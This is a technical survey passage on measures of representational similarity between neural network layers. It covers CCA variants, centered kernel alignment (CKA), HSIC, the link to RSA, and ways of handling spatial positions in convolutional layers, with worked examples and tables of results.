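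SVCCA and PWCCA are both in tension with the original argument for CCA, which is that faintness is no reason to discard a direction, since the next layer can amplify it. For example, in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) multiplied each neuron's activation in three trained image classifiers by a random factor between 0 and 2, and adjusted the rest of each network so that its outputs stayed the same. CCA gives the original and altered layers a similarity of exactly 1, and so does PWCCA, because its weights make no difference when every correlation is 1. SVCCA is not guaranteed to give 1, because the rescaling can change which directions it keeps. Linear CKA, corrected for small-sample bias, gave 0.90 to 0.94. For this kind of change, which ordinary ReLU networks permit, plain CCA is the better guide to whether two networks compute the same thing.

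### Layers wider than the number of inputs

Kornblith and colleagues' objection about wide layers applies to any index with the same invariance as CCA. Suppose that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A and every representation Z. Their theorem states that if X and Y are both n-by-p matrices of rank n, then

s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Rank n means that no row is a weighted sum of the others, which requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

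The proof extends the earlier argument for square matrices. If p > n, appending p − n independent rows to X, all orthogonal to its existing rows, gives an invertible p × p matrix X′. Extending Y in the same way gives Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then A is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Strictly, the theorem does not cover centered activations, because their columns sum to zero and their rank is therefore at most n − 1. But the conclusion still holds at rank n − 1, because each layer's subspace then contains every centered column. In the example of the cat, dog and truck, there are three inputs, so the centered columns lie in a two-dimensional space. Each network's activations span that space, so both canonical correlations are 1. They would still be 1 if the second network's responses to the cat and the truck were swapped.

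The scores become inflated well before this point. Two subspaces of dimensions p₁ and p₂ must overlap if p₁ + p₂ exceeds n − 1, and each shared dimension adds a correlation of exactly 1. With 1,000 inputs and two layers of 600 independent neurons, at least 201 of the 600 correlations are 1, whatever the networks have learned.

Convolutional layers with each image's grid flattened into a single row are most at risk. The earlier example has 131,072 columns, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues thought it unnatural for an index to need more examples than the network saw in training. Fully connected layers of a few hundred neurons are much safer, and so are language models, because each token (a word or word fragment) can count as an input. Kornblith and colleagues compared translation models on 75,804 tokens, and CCA picked out the corresponding layer at least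 85% of the time.

The theorem doesn't undermine the memorisation experiment either, because Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's responses over all positions, which left at most 512 columns. Raghu and colleagues gave each position its own row when they compared the same layer in two networks. To compare different layers, they flattened the grid instead and used a Fourier transform to keep the calculation manageable.

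### Truncation, more inputs and regularisation

Truncation, as in SVCCA, can reduce the number of directions to well below n. The theorem no longer applies because the truncated measure is not invariant to all invertible linear transformations. However, the result depends on the cutoff. Kornblith and colleagues tried several cutoffs on a convolutional network and could not identify the corresponding layers with any of them.

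Using more inputs is the only remedy that keeps the invariance. notebook.community's *Introduction*, a tutorial by the developers of SVCCA and PWCCA, recommends five to ten times as many inputs as neurons and a baseline for chance. Its example compares the second hidden layers of two networks trained on handwritten digits, with 500 neurons each and 10,000 test images. The baseline uses tables of the same size filled with random numbers.

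| Measure | Trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

Even with 20 inputs per neuron, unrelated data have a mean correlation of 0.19, so 0.41 means little without the baseline. The tutorial calls SVCCA and PWCCA heuristics and warns that low-variance directions may matter in some networks. Following the tutorial's advice for the flattened layer above would require at least 655,000 images. A baseline can't replace these images, because once both layers fill the whole space, related and unrelated data both score 1. Williams and colleagues found that measures invariant to linear transformations also need more inputs than those invariant only to rotations before the measured distance settles.

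Regularised CCA penalises large coefficients, which makes it harder to use directions with little variance. One version, canonical ridge, weights a direction with squared singular value λ in proportion to λ/(λ + κ), where the user chooses κ. With κ = 1, a direction with λ = 100 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with λ = 0.01 keeps only 1%. Williams and colleagues used a similar method, replacing X with the mixture αX + (1 − α)Q_X. The resulting measure is invariant to any invertible linear transformation when α = 0, but only to rotations and reflections when α = 1. They considered some regularisation usually necessary because real layers often have directions with almost no variance, which make Q_X unstable to compute.

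Kornblith and colleagues decided against canonical ridge for exploratory work because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, the choice depends on the number of inputs, and it is unclear what "similarity" means when it varies with κ. They also showed that a suitably normalised version equals the mean squared canonical correlation when κ is 0 and the layers have equal width, and approaches linear CKA as κ goes to infinity.

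CCA remains in use despite these problems. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) uses PWCCA to relate the layers of speech models to external properties, and *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) applies a variant of SVCCA to language models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) uses the mean canonical correlation in a theoretical setting where linear invariance is an advantage.

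## Centered kernel alignment for deep networks (CKA)

Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index that works even when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, and that needs no cutoff for low-variance directions. Centered kernel alignment met both requirements once they replaced the label matrix with the Gram matrix of a second layer. The score then measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one layer match those in the other.

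### From pairs of inputs to pairs of neurons

For centered activations and the linear kernel, the two Gram matrices are XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and their inner product is tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). The trace of a product does not change when its last factor moves to the front, so

tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = tr((YᵀX)(YᵀX)ᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖².

The last step holds because the trace of a matrix times its transpose is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. YᵀX has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each layer, and that entry is the dot product of their responses over all n inputs. Comparing the layers through every pair of inputs therefore gives the same number as comparing them through every pair of neurons.

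In the cat, dog and truck example, YᵀX has the rows (9, 0), (4, −1) and (5, 1). The squares of its entries add up to 124, which is the inner product of the two Gram matrices.

The identity also saves computation. With 10,000 inputs and two layers of 500 neurons, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has 250,000. For a flattened convolutional layer with more columns than inputs, using the Gram matrices takes less computation.

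### HSIC and its normalisation

Dividing each entry of YᵀX by n − 1 gives the covariance of two neurons, so ‖YᵀX‖²/(n − 1)² is the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, extended this quantity to other kernels. Their Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, estimated from n inputs, is

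HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

HSIC was proposed as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With a linear kernel, it can miss a dependence. For example, if x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², then x determines y completely, but their covariance is zero, so linear HSIC is zero too. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC computed over the whole population is zero only if the variables are independent.

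HSIC still depends on scale: multiplying X by 10 multiplies the linear version by 100. Dividing by the square root of each layer's HSIC with itself removes this effect:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel, which leaves the centered alignment ρ of Cortes and colleagues. For the linear kernel it becomes

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear CKA is 0 when every neuron in one layer is uncorrelated with every neuron in the other. It is 1 when the centered Gram matrices are proportional, which happens when one layer is a rotated or reflected copy of the other, up to overall scale. The two animal networks have a linear CKA of 124/√(202 × 82) = 0.96. Swapping the second network's responses to the cat and the truck lowers it to 0.59, but both canonical correlations stay at 1.

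One of the two matrices can still come from labels. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, computed CKA between the labels and each of ten layers in 36 networks trained on CIFAR-10. CKA rose with depth on both training and test images. In one network, the last two layers had a CKA of nearly 1 with the training labels, but the network classified only 75.2% of test images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the best network. A high CKA on the training images therefore shows that a layer groups those images by class, but it may not group new images as well.

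HSIC can also serve as the basis of a distance. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, studied the square root of

HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L).

If two centered Gram matrices are each scaled to have Frobenius norm 1, the squared Frobenius distance between them is 2 − 2·CKA. Without this scaling, the distance also reflects differences in the matrices' overall size. The unsquared distance obeys the triangle inequality, which helps when comparing three or more networks.

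### The same formula in statistics and neuroscience

Statisticians know linear CKA as the RV coefficient, which Escoufier introduced in the early 1970s, long before it was called CKA. Food scientists, for example, use it to compare tasters' ratings of a set of wines with chemical measurements of the same wines. In *Tests of independence and Beyond*, Josse and Holmes (2013) reviewed such coefficients and found that different disciplines had repeatedly rediscovered them. Machine learning researchers working on HSIC, in particular, seemed to have overlooked the RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues pointed out that linear CKA is equivalent to both the RV coefficient and Tucker's congruence coefficient, a cosine that psychologists have used since the 1950s to compare the results of factor analyses.

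Josse and Holmes note that when each table has a single column, the RV coefficient is the square of the correlation, so a linear CKA of 0.5 between two single neurons corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. They also warn that preprocessing affects the score. Rescaling every neuron to unit variance beforehand makes the numerator a sum of squared correlations instead of squared covariances, which can change the score considerably.

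In neuroscience the closest relative is representational similarity analysis (RSA). Researchers usually record a distance between the responses to each pair of stimuli, then correlate the tables of distances from two systems. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that a centering step makes the two methods identical. Any kernel defines a table of squared distances

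D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij.

A kernel matrix K defines a distance matrix D with entries D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. For the linear kernel, these are squared Euclidean distances. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centering removes both and gives HDH = −2HKH, where H is the centering matrix. The factor of −2 appears for both representations and cancels, so the cosine between their centered distance matrices equals CKA.

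RSA studies usually omit the centering, so even unrelated systems get a positive score, because distances are never negative. Suppose a neuron in one system responds to three stimuli with 1, −1 and 0, and a neuron in another responds with 1, 1 and −2. The dot product of the responses is 0, and so is linear CKA. The squared distances between pairs of stimuli are 4, 1 and 1 in the first system and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and their cosine is 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane brings the uncentered score below 1/3. The equivalence does not cover versions of RSA that compare only the ranks of the distances.

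### Why rotations should not matter but stretching should

Linear CKA has the invariances that Kornblith and colleagues recommended. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation leaves it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others can change it. They support this recommendation with their theorem on wide layers and an argument about how gradient descent learns.

The simplest case is a linear readout that gradient descent fits to a layer by least squares. Each step multiplies the remaining error along the i-th direction of variation by 1 − ηλ_i, where η is the learning rate and λ_i is the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance. For example, if η = 0.005 and two directions have singular values of 10 and 1, the factors are 0.5 and 0.995, so after ten steps 0.1% of the error remains along the first direction and 95% along the second. Rotating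 the activations leaves every λ_i unchanged, so learning proceeds as before, but stretching them changes the λ_i and therefore what the readout learns in a limited time. Similarly, when a whole network's random starting weights have no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same range of outcomes, but training on stretched ones does not.

The argument also holds only if the large directions are consistent between networks. To check this, Kornblith and colleagues took an intermediate layer from one network and coloured each CIFAR-10 test image according to its position along the layer's two largest directions. They plotted the same images along the two largest directions of the same layer in a network trained from a different random initialisation, and the arrangement of colours was similar. Distances between images depend mostly on these large directions and are useful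 in practice, for instance in programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting.

The argument is weaker for judging finished networks, because the final weights can still amplify a low-variance direction. Linear CKA also depends on how many neurons carry the same signal. If a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance and we add nine copies of the first, the next layer can compute exactly the same functions from either version, but the linear CKA between them is 0.77. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) includes a proof that networks can represent the same function, and match exactly apart from the scaling and duplication of features, even when their linear CKA is not close to 1.

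### How much each direction counts

The singular value decomposition shows exactly where linear CKA and CCA part ways. Let u_i be the i-th direction of variation in X, written as n numbers with total length 1, and let λ_i be its squared singular value. Let v_j and μ_j be the same for Y. Then K = Σ λ_i u_iu_iᵀ and L = Σ μ_j v_jv_jᵀ, and the inner product of u_iu_iᵀ with v_jv_jᵀ is (u_i·v_j)². Therefore

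CKA = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (u_i·v_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² · Σ μ_j²).

The mean squared canonical correlation contains the same terms without the weights:

(1/p₁) Σ_i Σ_j (u_i·v_j)².

Linear regression of X on Y lies between the two. The share of variance it explains weights each term by λ_i alone, so it takes account of variance in X but not in Y.

Suppose two layers each have two directions. The first direction is the same in both layers and has a singular value of 10 in each. The second directions are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a singular value of 1. The squared singular values are 100 and 1, so linear CKA is (100 × 100)/(100² + 1²) = 10,000/10,001.

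| Index | Weight of each pair of directions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | None | 0.5 |
| Linear regression of X on Y | Variance in X | 0.990 |
| Linear CKA | Variance in X × variance in Y | 0.9999 |

SVCCA gives 1 or 0.5, depending on whether its cutoff removes the second direction.

The unshared direction holds only 1% of the variance, so 0.9999 describes the overall geometry fairly. But if that 1% carries the class label, the score is a poor guide to what a readout can recover. Even if the unshared direction has a singular value of 5 in both layers, and so holds a fifth of the variance, linear CKA is still 0.94.

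Trained networks may share only a small part of their representations. Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10 direction by direction and found that they agreed mainly along the directions of greatest variance. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

### Matching layers across random starts

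Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for similarity indexes. When two networks of the same design are trained from different random starts, the index should rate each layer in the first as most similar to the layer at the same position in the second. They trained ten small convolutional networks with ten layers each on CIFAR-10, left out the output layer, and recorded how often each index identified the right layer. With nine candidates, guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

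They repeated the test with ten Transformers, the design behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed about 8% of the time. Each sublayer normalises its input, rescales every neuron separately, applies either attention (which combines information from different words) or a small feed-forward network, and adds the result to the sublayer's original input. The activations can be taken after any of these four steps.

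| Index | Convolutional | Transformer: normalised | Rescaled | Attention or feed-forward | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4% | 85.3% | 85.3% | 94.9% | 90.9% |
| CCA, mean squared | 10.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 78.2% | 83.0% | 89.5% | 75.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared | 15.1% | 85.4% | 86.9% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 87.0% |
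| Linear regression | 45.4% | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, width 0.2 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian CKA, width 0.4 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| Gaussian CKA, width 0.8 | 99.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 90.0% |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly, while no CCA variant did much better than guessing. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalization, reached only 22.2% accuracy. A layer with large activations tends to have a high HSIC with every other layer, so other layers are wrongly matched to it.

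The Transformer result gets less attention and is much less favourable to linear CKA. Every index did far better than guessing, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. A likely reason for the difference from the convolutional networks is layer width. All the Transformer sublayers are equally wide, whereas in the convolutional networks the first layer produces 16,384 numbers per image and the last layer before the output produces 64. For two unrelated layers, the mean squared canonical correlation is roughly the width of the wider layer divided by the number of inputs. With 50,000 images, that is 0.33 when either layer is the first and 0.001 when both are among the narrowest. Wide layers can therefore score as close matches whatever they compute, which may be why the mean correlation did worse than guessing on the convolutional networks.

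The Transformers also provide some evidence that scale carries information. Rescaling individual neurons is an invertible linear map, so it does not change the CCA results. Linear CKA improved from 78.6% to 95.6% after the rescaling. It also showed a regular difference, which CCA could not detect, between attention and feed-forward sublayers in all the networks.

Other experiments have reproduced the convolutional result. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, across five networks of a deeper design called ResNet-18, each layer had its highest CKA with the corresponding layer.

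### What the layer-matching test takes for granted

The test assumes that layers at the same position in different networks perform the same function. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, justified this by noting that networks trained from different random initializations make highly correlated predictions on data similar to their training data. But networks can produce similar outputs through different intermediate steps. If one network completed some stage of the computation a layer earlier than another, an index that correctly detected this would fail the test.

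An index can also pass the test for the wrong reason, because some layers are evidently easy to recognise from features that have little to do with what they compute. In the convolutional networks, the nine layers come in five sizes. Matching them by size alone, and choosing at random among layers of equal size, would succeed 5 times in 9, or 56% of the time, which is better than every index in the table except CKA. Size can't account for CKA's success rate of 99.3%, and it doesn't help to match layers in the Transformers.

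The test also checks only the order of the scores. An index could give corresponding layers 0.3 and all others 0.2 and still get a perfect score. Ding and colleagues ran a harder test on two copies of the language model BERT trained from different random initializations. They compared the distance between corresponding layers of the two copies with the distance between different layers of one copy. Under PWCCA, the two seventh layers were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. Under CKA, they were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to the fourth or tenth layer of the same network. PWCCA can therefore match layers well, as it did for the translation models, and still rate two training runs as very different.

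Success at matching layers does not carry over to every other task. *ContraSim* (2023) compared similarity indexes on three benchmarks. CKA predicted layers better than SVCCA and PWCCA did. Two simpler measures did poorly at predicting layers and at matching images with captions, but beat CKA on a multilingual benchmark.

### Finding redundant layers

Kornblith and colleagues then applied linear CKA to comparisons with no known right answer. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, had similar early layers but less similar later ones. Both differed much more from untrained networks. When they compared a shallow network with a deeper one, the deeper network's additional layers seemed to fit between the shallow network's layers. They also computed CKA separately within each class, and the averages were close to the ordinary scores. Agreement about the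 ten classes alone therefore can't explain the similarity between networks.

In their best-known application of CKA, Kornblith et al. (2019) made a plain convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers. Going from 10 to 18 layers raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but accuracy fell to 93.7% with 34 layers and 91.3% with 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers had a high CKA with the last layer, suggesting that they added little.

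In the shallower networks, linear classifiers trained on each layer's activations became steadily more accurate with depth. In the 66-layer network, accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through. Residual networks did not show this problem.

Such blocks of similar layers need careful interpretation, because a single direction in the activations can account for most of the similarity. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) later found large blocks in the CKA tables of very wide or very deep networks. The layers within a block preserved one dominant direction and passed it on, and removing that direction from the activations made most of the block disappear.

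The eigenvalue formula shows how a single shared direction can make linear CKA high. Suppose two layers share a direction with a variance of 20, and each also has 50 directions with a variance of 1, all unrelated to the other layer's. Linear CKA is 400/(400 + 50) = 0.89, although the shared direction accounts for less than a third of each layer's variance.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the dominant direction to a small group of images with unusually large activations. These images share a visual feature, which varies with the random initialization. They alone account for the blocks in linear CKA. A high score between two layers may therefore mostly reflect their responses to a few images. The evidence for redundancy in the 66-layer network is much stronger with the linear classifiers than with CKA alone.

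### Linear and Gaussian kernels

CKA works with any kernel, but Kornblith and colleagues made the linear one their default because a Gaussian kernel gave similar results in most of their experiments. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−d_ij²/(2σ²)),

where d_ij is the distance between two rows and σ is the width, or bandwidth. They set σ to a fraction of the median distance within each layer, so that multiplying all activations by a constant has no effect. The widths in the table above are these fractions.

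Alvarez (2022), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved that Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as σ grows. For large σ,

exp(−d_ij²/(2σ²)) ≈ 1 − d_ij²/(2σ²),

with an error of order 1/σ⁴. Centering removes the 1, because it is the same for every pair. The squared distance equals x_i·x_i + x_j·x_j − 2x_i·x_j, and centering also removes the first two terms, as it does in the proof for RSA. What remains is the centered linear kernel divided by σ², and CKA doesn't depend on a constant factor. The difference between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², so doubling the bandwidth eventually cuts it to a quarter. Without centering the proof fails: the 1 dominates, and the alignment of any two layers approaches 1.

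How large the bandwidth σ must be for Gaussian CKA to approximate linear CKA depends on the data. Alvarez defines a layer's eccentricity as the largest distance between its representations of two inputs divided by the median distance, and uses the larger of the two layers' values. If σ, in units of the median distance, is at least half this eccentricity, Gaussian and linear CKA differ by at most a constant times (eccentricity/σ)². He therefore recommends a bandwidth below the eccentricity to capture nonlinear structure.

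He tested this by comparing hidden layers within small networks trained on 12 datasets. The bandwidth at which the 1/σ² pattern began correlated with eccentricity at 0.85. At bandwidths of a quarter of the median distance or less, Gaussian and linear CKA differed by more than 20% on several classification datasets, and by more than 70% on one of them when the networks were wide. On most of the regression datasets, the two measures stayed close at every bandwidth.

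*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that small bandwidths make CKA depend mainly on which inputs are close neighbours. But as σ shrinks towards zero, both Gram matrices approach the identity matrix, so their centered versions approach H and CKA approaches 1 for any two layers that give every input a different response. The useful range lies between these extremes, and the choice of bandwidth within it can affect the results of the matching test. For Transformer activations after the addition step, CKA identified 98.1% of the layers with a width of 0.4, 76.2% with a width of 0.2, and 73.6% with a linear kernel.

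## Adapting CKA to convolutional layers

To apply CKA to a convolutional layer, one must decide how to treat the positions in its grid of channel vectors. Kornblith and colleagues flattened each image's grid into one row, while other researchers have given each position its own row or averaged over the positions. For the same pair of layers, this choice alone can change the score from 0 to 1.

### Three numerators for linear CKA

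Suppose two layers each have a grid of S positions. Let X_s be the n-by-c matrix of the first layer's activations at position s, with every column centered, and let Y_t be the same for position t in the second layer. Each treatment combines these matrices differently, which changes the numerator of linear CKA.

| Treatment | Size of the table | Numerator |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened | n by Sc | Σ_s Σ_t ‖Y_tᵀX_s‖² |
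| Positions as extra samples | nS by c | ‖Σ_s Y_sᵀX_s‖² |
| Pooled | n by c | ‖(Σ_t Y_t)ᵀ(Σ_s X_s)‖² |

Flattening squares the covariances before adding them, so they cannot cancel, and a relation between any two positions raises the score. Pooling over positions and treating positions as extra samples both add the covariances before squaring, so a positive covariance at one position can cancel a negative one elsewhere. Pooling adds the covariances from all pairs of positions, while the extra-samples version adds only those from matching positions.

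In a small example, a layer of the first network has two positions and one channel, and its centered activations on four images are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The second network is a copy of the first with one change.

| Change in the second network | Flattened | Extra samples | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the positions in every image | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap the positions in the second image only | 0.63 | 0.33 | 1 |
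| Reverse the sign at the second position in every image | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After flattening, rearranging the grid in the same way for every image doesn't change the similarity score, because it only reorders the terms of the double sum. Williams and colleagues showed that images of handwritten digits were equivalent, under a flattened measure, to a version with the pixels shuffled. A convolutional layer could not use the two versions interchangeably, because it combines neighbouring positions.

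Treating positions as extra samples is the strictest of the three methods, because whenever it gives a score of 1, the other two do as well. It gives a score of 1 only if a single rotation of the channels, up to overall scale, turns one layer into the other at every position. It ignores relations between different positions, so it can miss the similarity when a second network represents the same content one position to the left. It also requires grids of equal size.

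Pooling discards spatial position, even when the arrangement differs from image to image. It can't distinguish a cat to the left of a dog from a dog to the left of a cat unless the channel vectors encode the arrangement.

Each treatment corresponds to a different kind of linear readout. A readout on the flattened layer has separate weights for every position. A readout on the extra-samples table applies the same weights at every position and produces a map, as a 1×1 convolution does. A readout on the pooled layer also applies the same weights at every position but adds up the results, as many image classifiers do to produce their final scores. Pooling is therefore a natural choice for the last convolutional layer of such a classifier, but a poor one for a network that must outline objects.

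The formulas above subtract each channel's mean separately at each position. Stacking the positions before centering removes only one mean per channel, which leaves any spatial pattern common to all images, such as weaker responses near the border. This pattern can raise the score of two networks whose responses to the images are otherwise unrelated.

### One layer with two Gram matrices

The difference also shows up within a single network. Let e₁ and e₂ be two channel vectors of length 1 at right angles, standing for two features. Image A has the first feature on the left, B has it on the right, and C has the second feature on the left:

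A = (e₁, 0), B = (0, e₁), C = (e₂, 0).

Each entry of the flattened Gram matrix is the sum of the dot products at matching positions. Each image has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with the other two, so the matrix is the identity. Pooling turns A and B into the same vector, e₁, so their similarity rises to 1, while both still have a similarity of 0 with C.

To compare the two matrices, center them both. The flattened matrix becomes H, which has norm √2. The pooled matrix becomes a matrix with norm 4/3, and its inner product with H is also 4/3. The CKA between them is therefore

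(4/3) / (√2 × 4/3) = 0.71.

Both matrices come from the same activations, so the gap between 0.71 and 1 is due entirely to how the grid was handled.

There are also kernels between these two extremes. They have the form

K = Σ_s Σ_t w_st X_sX_tᵀ,

where w_st is the weight given to the pair of positions s and t. Flattening uses a weight of 1 when s = t and 0 otherwise. Pooling uses 1 for every pair. If the weight falls gradually with the distance between the positions, a small shift costs a little similarity and a large one costs more. With a weight of 0.5 for neighbouring positions, for example, A and B have a similarity of 0.5. The result is a valid kernel whenever the table of weights is itself a valid Gram matrix, as it is for a Gaussian function of distance.

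Pooling over small neighbourhoods has a similar effect. *Kernel-based Translations of Convolutional Networks* (2019), which rebuilds standard image networks out of kernels, describes spatial pooling as a way to approximately account for the distance between patches when comparing images.

"Generalised CKA" is a convenient name for CKA with any kernel adapted to a layer's structure in this way, but the term has no single agreed formula. A survey of similarity measures for large models, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), names unbiased, kernel and class-conditional variants of CKA, none of them designed for convolutional layers. A paper that reports CKA for an image network therefore needs to state how the Gram matrix was built.

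### The Fourier method in SVCCA

In SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues flattened the grid only when comparing different layers, because neurons in different layers don't respond to corresponding patches of the image. Flattening produces very large matrices. For the earlier example of a 32-by-32 grid with 128 channels, the covariance matrix has about 17 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues avoided most of these entries by applying a discrete Fourier transform to each channel, which rewrites its grid of activations as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies.

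The method assumes that the set of images contains every shifted copy of each image, with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other. It also assumes that all layers up to the ones compared are convolutional or pooling layers that wrap around at the edges in the same way. Shifting an image then shifts the activations, so the covariance between two neurons depends only on their channels and the displacement between their positions.

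A matrix with this repeating structure is circulant, and the Fourier transform makes every circulant matrix diagonal. After the transform, activations at different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the large covariance matrix splits into 1,024 blocks, one per frequency, each with 128 rows and columns. Together the blocks have about 17 million entries, a thousandth of the original number. By Raghu and colleagues' estimate of how computation grows with matrix size, the matrix calculations for this layer take about 33,000 times fewer operations. The transform does not change the canonical correlations, because it acts on each layer as a rotation (with complex numbers).

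The method also eases the problem of wide layers. Each block compares 128 directions across all the images, so 50,000 images are plenty, whereas the full flattened table has more columns than images. The same method would work for flattened linear CKA, because the transform doesn't change the numerator and only the blocks contribute to it.

Real data satisfy the assumptions only approximately. Raghu and colleagues checked one channel of a residual network trained on ImageNet. The covariance matrix after the transform was close to diagonal with ordinary images, and exactly diagonal when they added all the shifted copies of the images.

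They used the method to compare a residual network with a plain convolutional one, both trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks' lower layers were noticeably similar, but the similarity fell towards the top. They also measured how strongly each layer of an ImageNet network correlated with its output scores for a fire engine and four dog breeds. The correlation rose earlier in the network for the fire engine than for the dogs, and followed nearly identical curves for breeds that look alike.

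The Fourier method speeds up the flattened comparison without changing what it measures. The scores are as blind to a scrambled grid as before.

### One shift for the whole network

Williams and colleagues changed the comparison to account for shifts. When a convolutional layer wraps around at the edges and moves its filters one position at a time, shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. They reasoned that two layers should therefore count as equivalent if one is a shifted copy of the other, but not if one is a scrambled copy.

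Their convolutional metric allows one vertical shift, one horizontal shift and one rotation of the channels, each the same for every image. Computing it means trying every possible shift, finding the best rotation for each, and taking the smallest remaining distance between the two networks. In the digit example, the metric treated a uniformly shifted set of pictures as equivalent to the original and the shuffled set as different.

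Trying every shift takes a lot of computation. The table gives the order of the number of operations for n images on an h-by-w grid with c channels. The last column evaluates this for 10,000 images and the layer above, ignoring constant factors.

| Version | Growth in cost | Example layer |
|---|---|---|
| Best shift and channel rotation | nh²w²c² + hwc³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Channel rotation only | nhwc² + c³ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
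| Flattened, with any rotation | nh²w²c² + h³w³c³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

Williams and colleagues ran the full search on layers from two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. When two layers had grids of different sizes, they enlarged the smaller grid by interpolation. The best shifts were typically close to zero, as one would expect when both networks receive the same images and nothing causes either network to shift the images' contents.

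They therefore dropped the shifts for large comparisons, leaving only the channel rotation. This again treats spatial positions as extra samples, but it measures the distance after the best rotation instead of CKA. It needs far fewer images than flattening. On one layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, the flattened distance was still rising with all 10,000 test images, while the convolutional distance approached its final value sooner.

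Shifting all images by the same amount can't align an object that appears on the left in one photograph and on the right in another. Images A and B above would remain dissimilar, because moving both by one position leaves the feature on opposite sides.

### Matching positions between two images

Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024) addressed this second problem in *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* by aligning pairs of images within a single network before comparing networks. They describe Williams and colleagues' earlier method as finding the best shift for each pair of images, but Williams and colleagues' definition applies a single shift to the whole set of images when aligning two networks.

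For images i and j, Wald and colleagues compute the dot product of every position's channel vector in one image with every position's vector in the other. They then pair up the positions, using each one once, so that the total is as large as possible:

K_ij = max over π of Σ_s x_i,s · x_j,π(s).

Here x_i,s is the channel vector of image i at position s, and π is a reordering of the positions, chosen separately for each pair of images. The resulting n-by-n matrix can replace the ordinary Gram matrix in CKA. Because positions are matched only within each network, the two networks can have grids of different sizes.

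For A, B and C, matching gives the same similarities as pooling. Two more images show how the methods differ. D has both features on the left and nothing on the right, while E has one feature on each side:

D = (e₁ + e₂, 0), E = (e₁, e₂).

If e₁ stands for red and e₂ for round, D might show a red ball and E a red box beside a white ball.

| Pair | Flattened | Pooled | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
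| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and D, or E and E | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D and E | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Pooling adds both features together in each image, so D and E become identical. Matching keeps each position's vector whole, which separates D from E. Over all five images, the CKA between the pooled and matched tables is 0.75.

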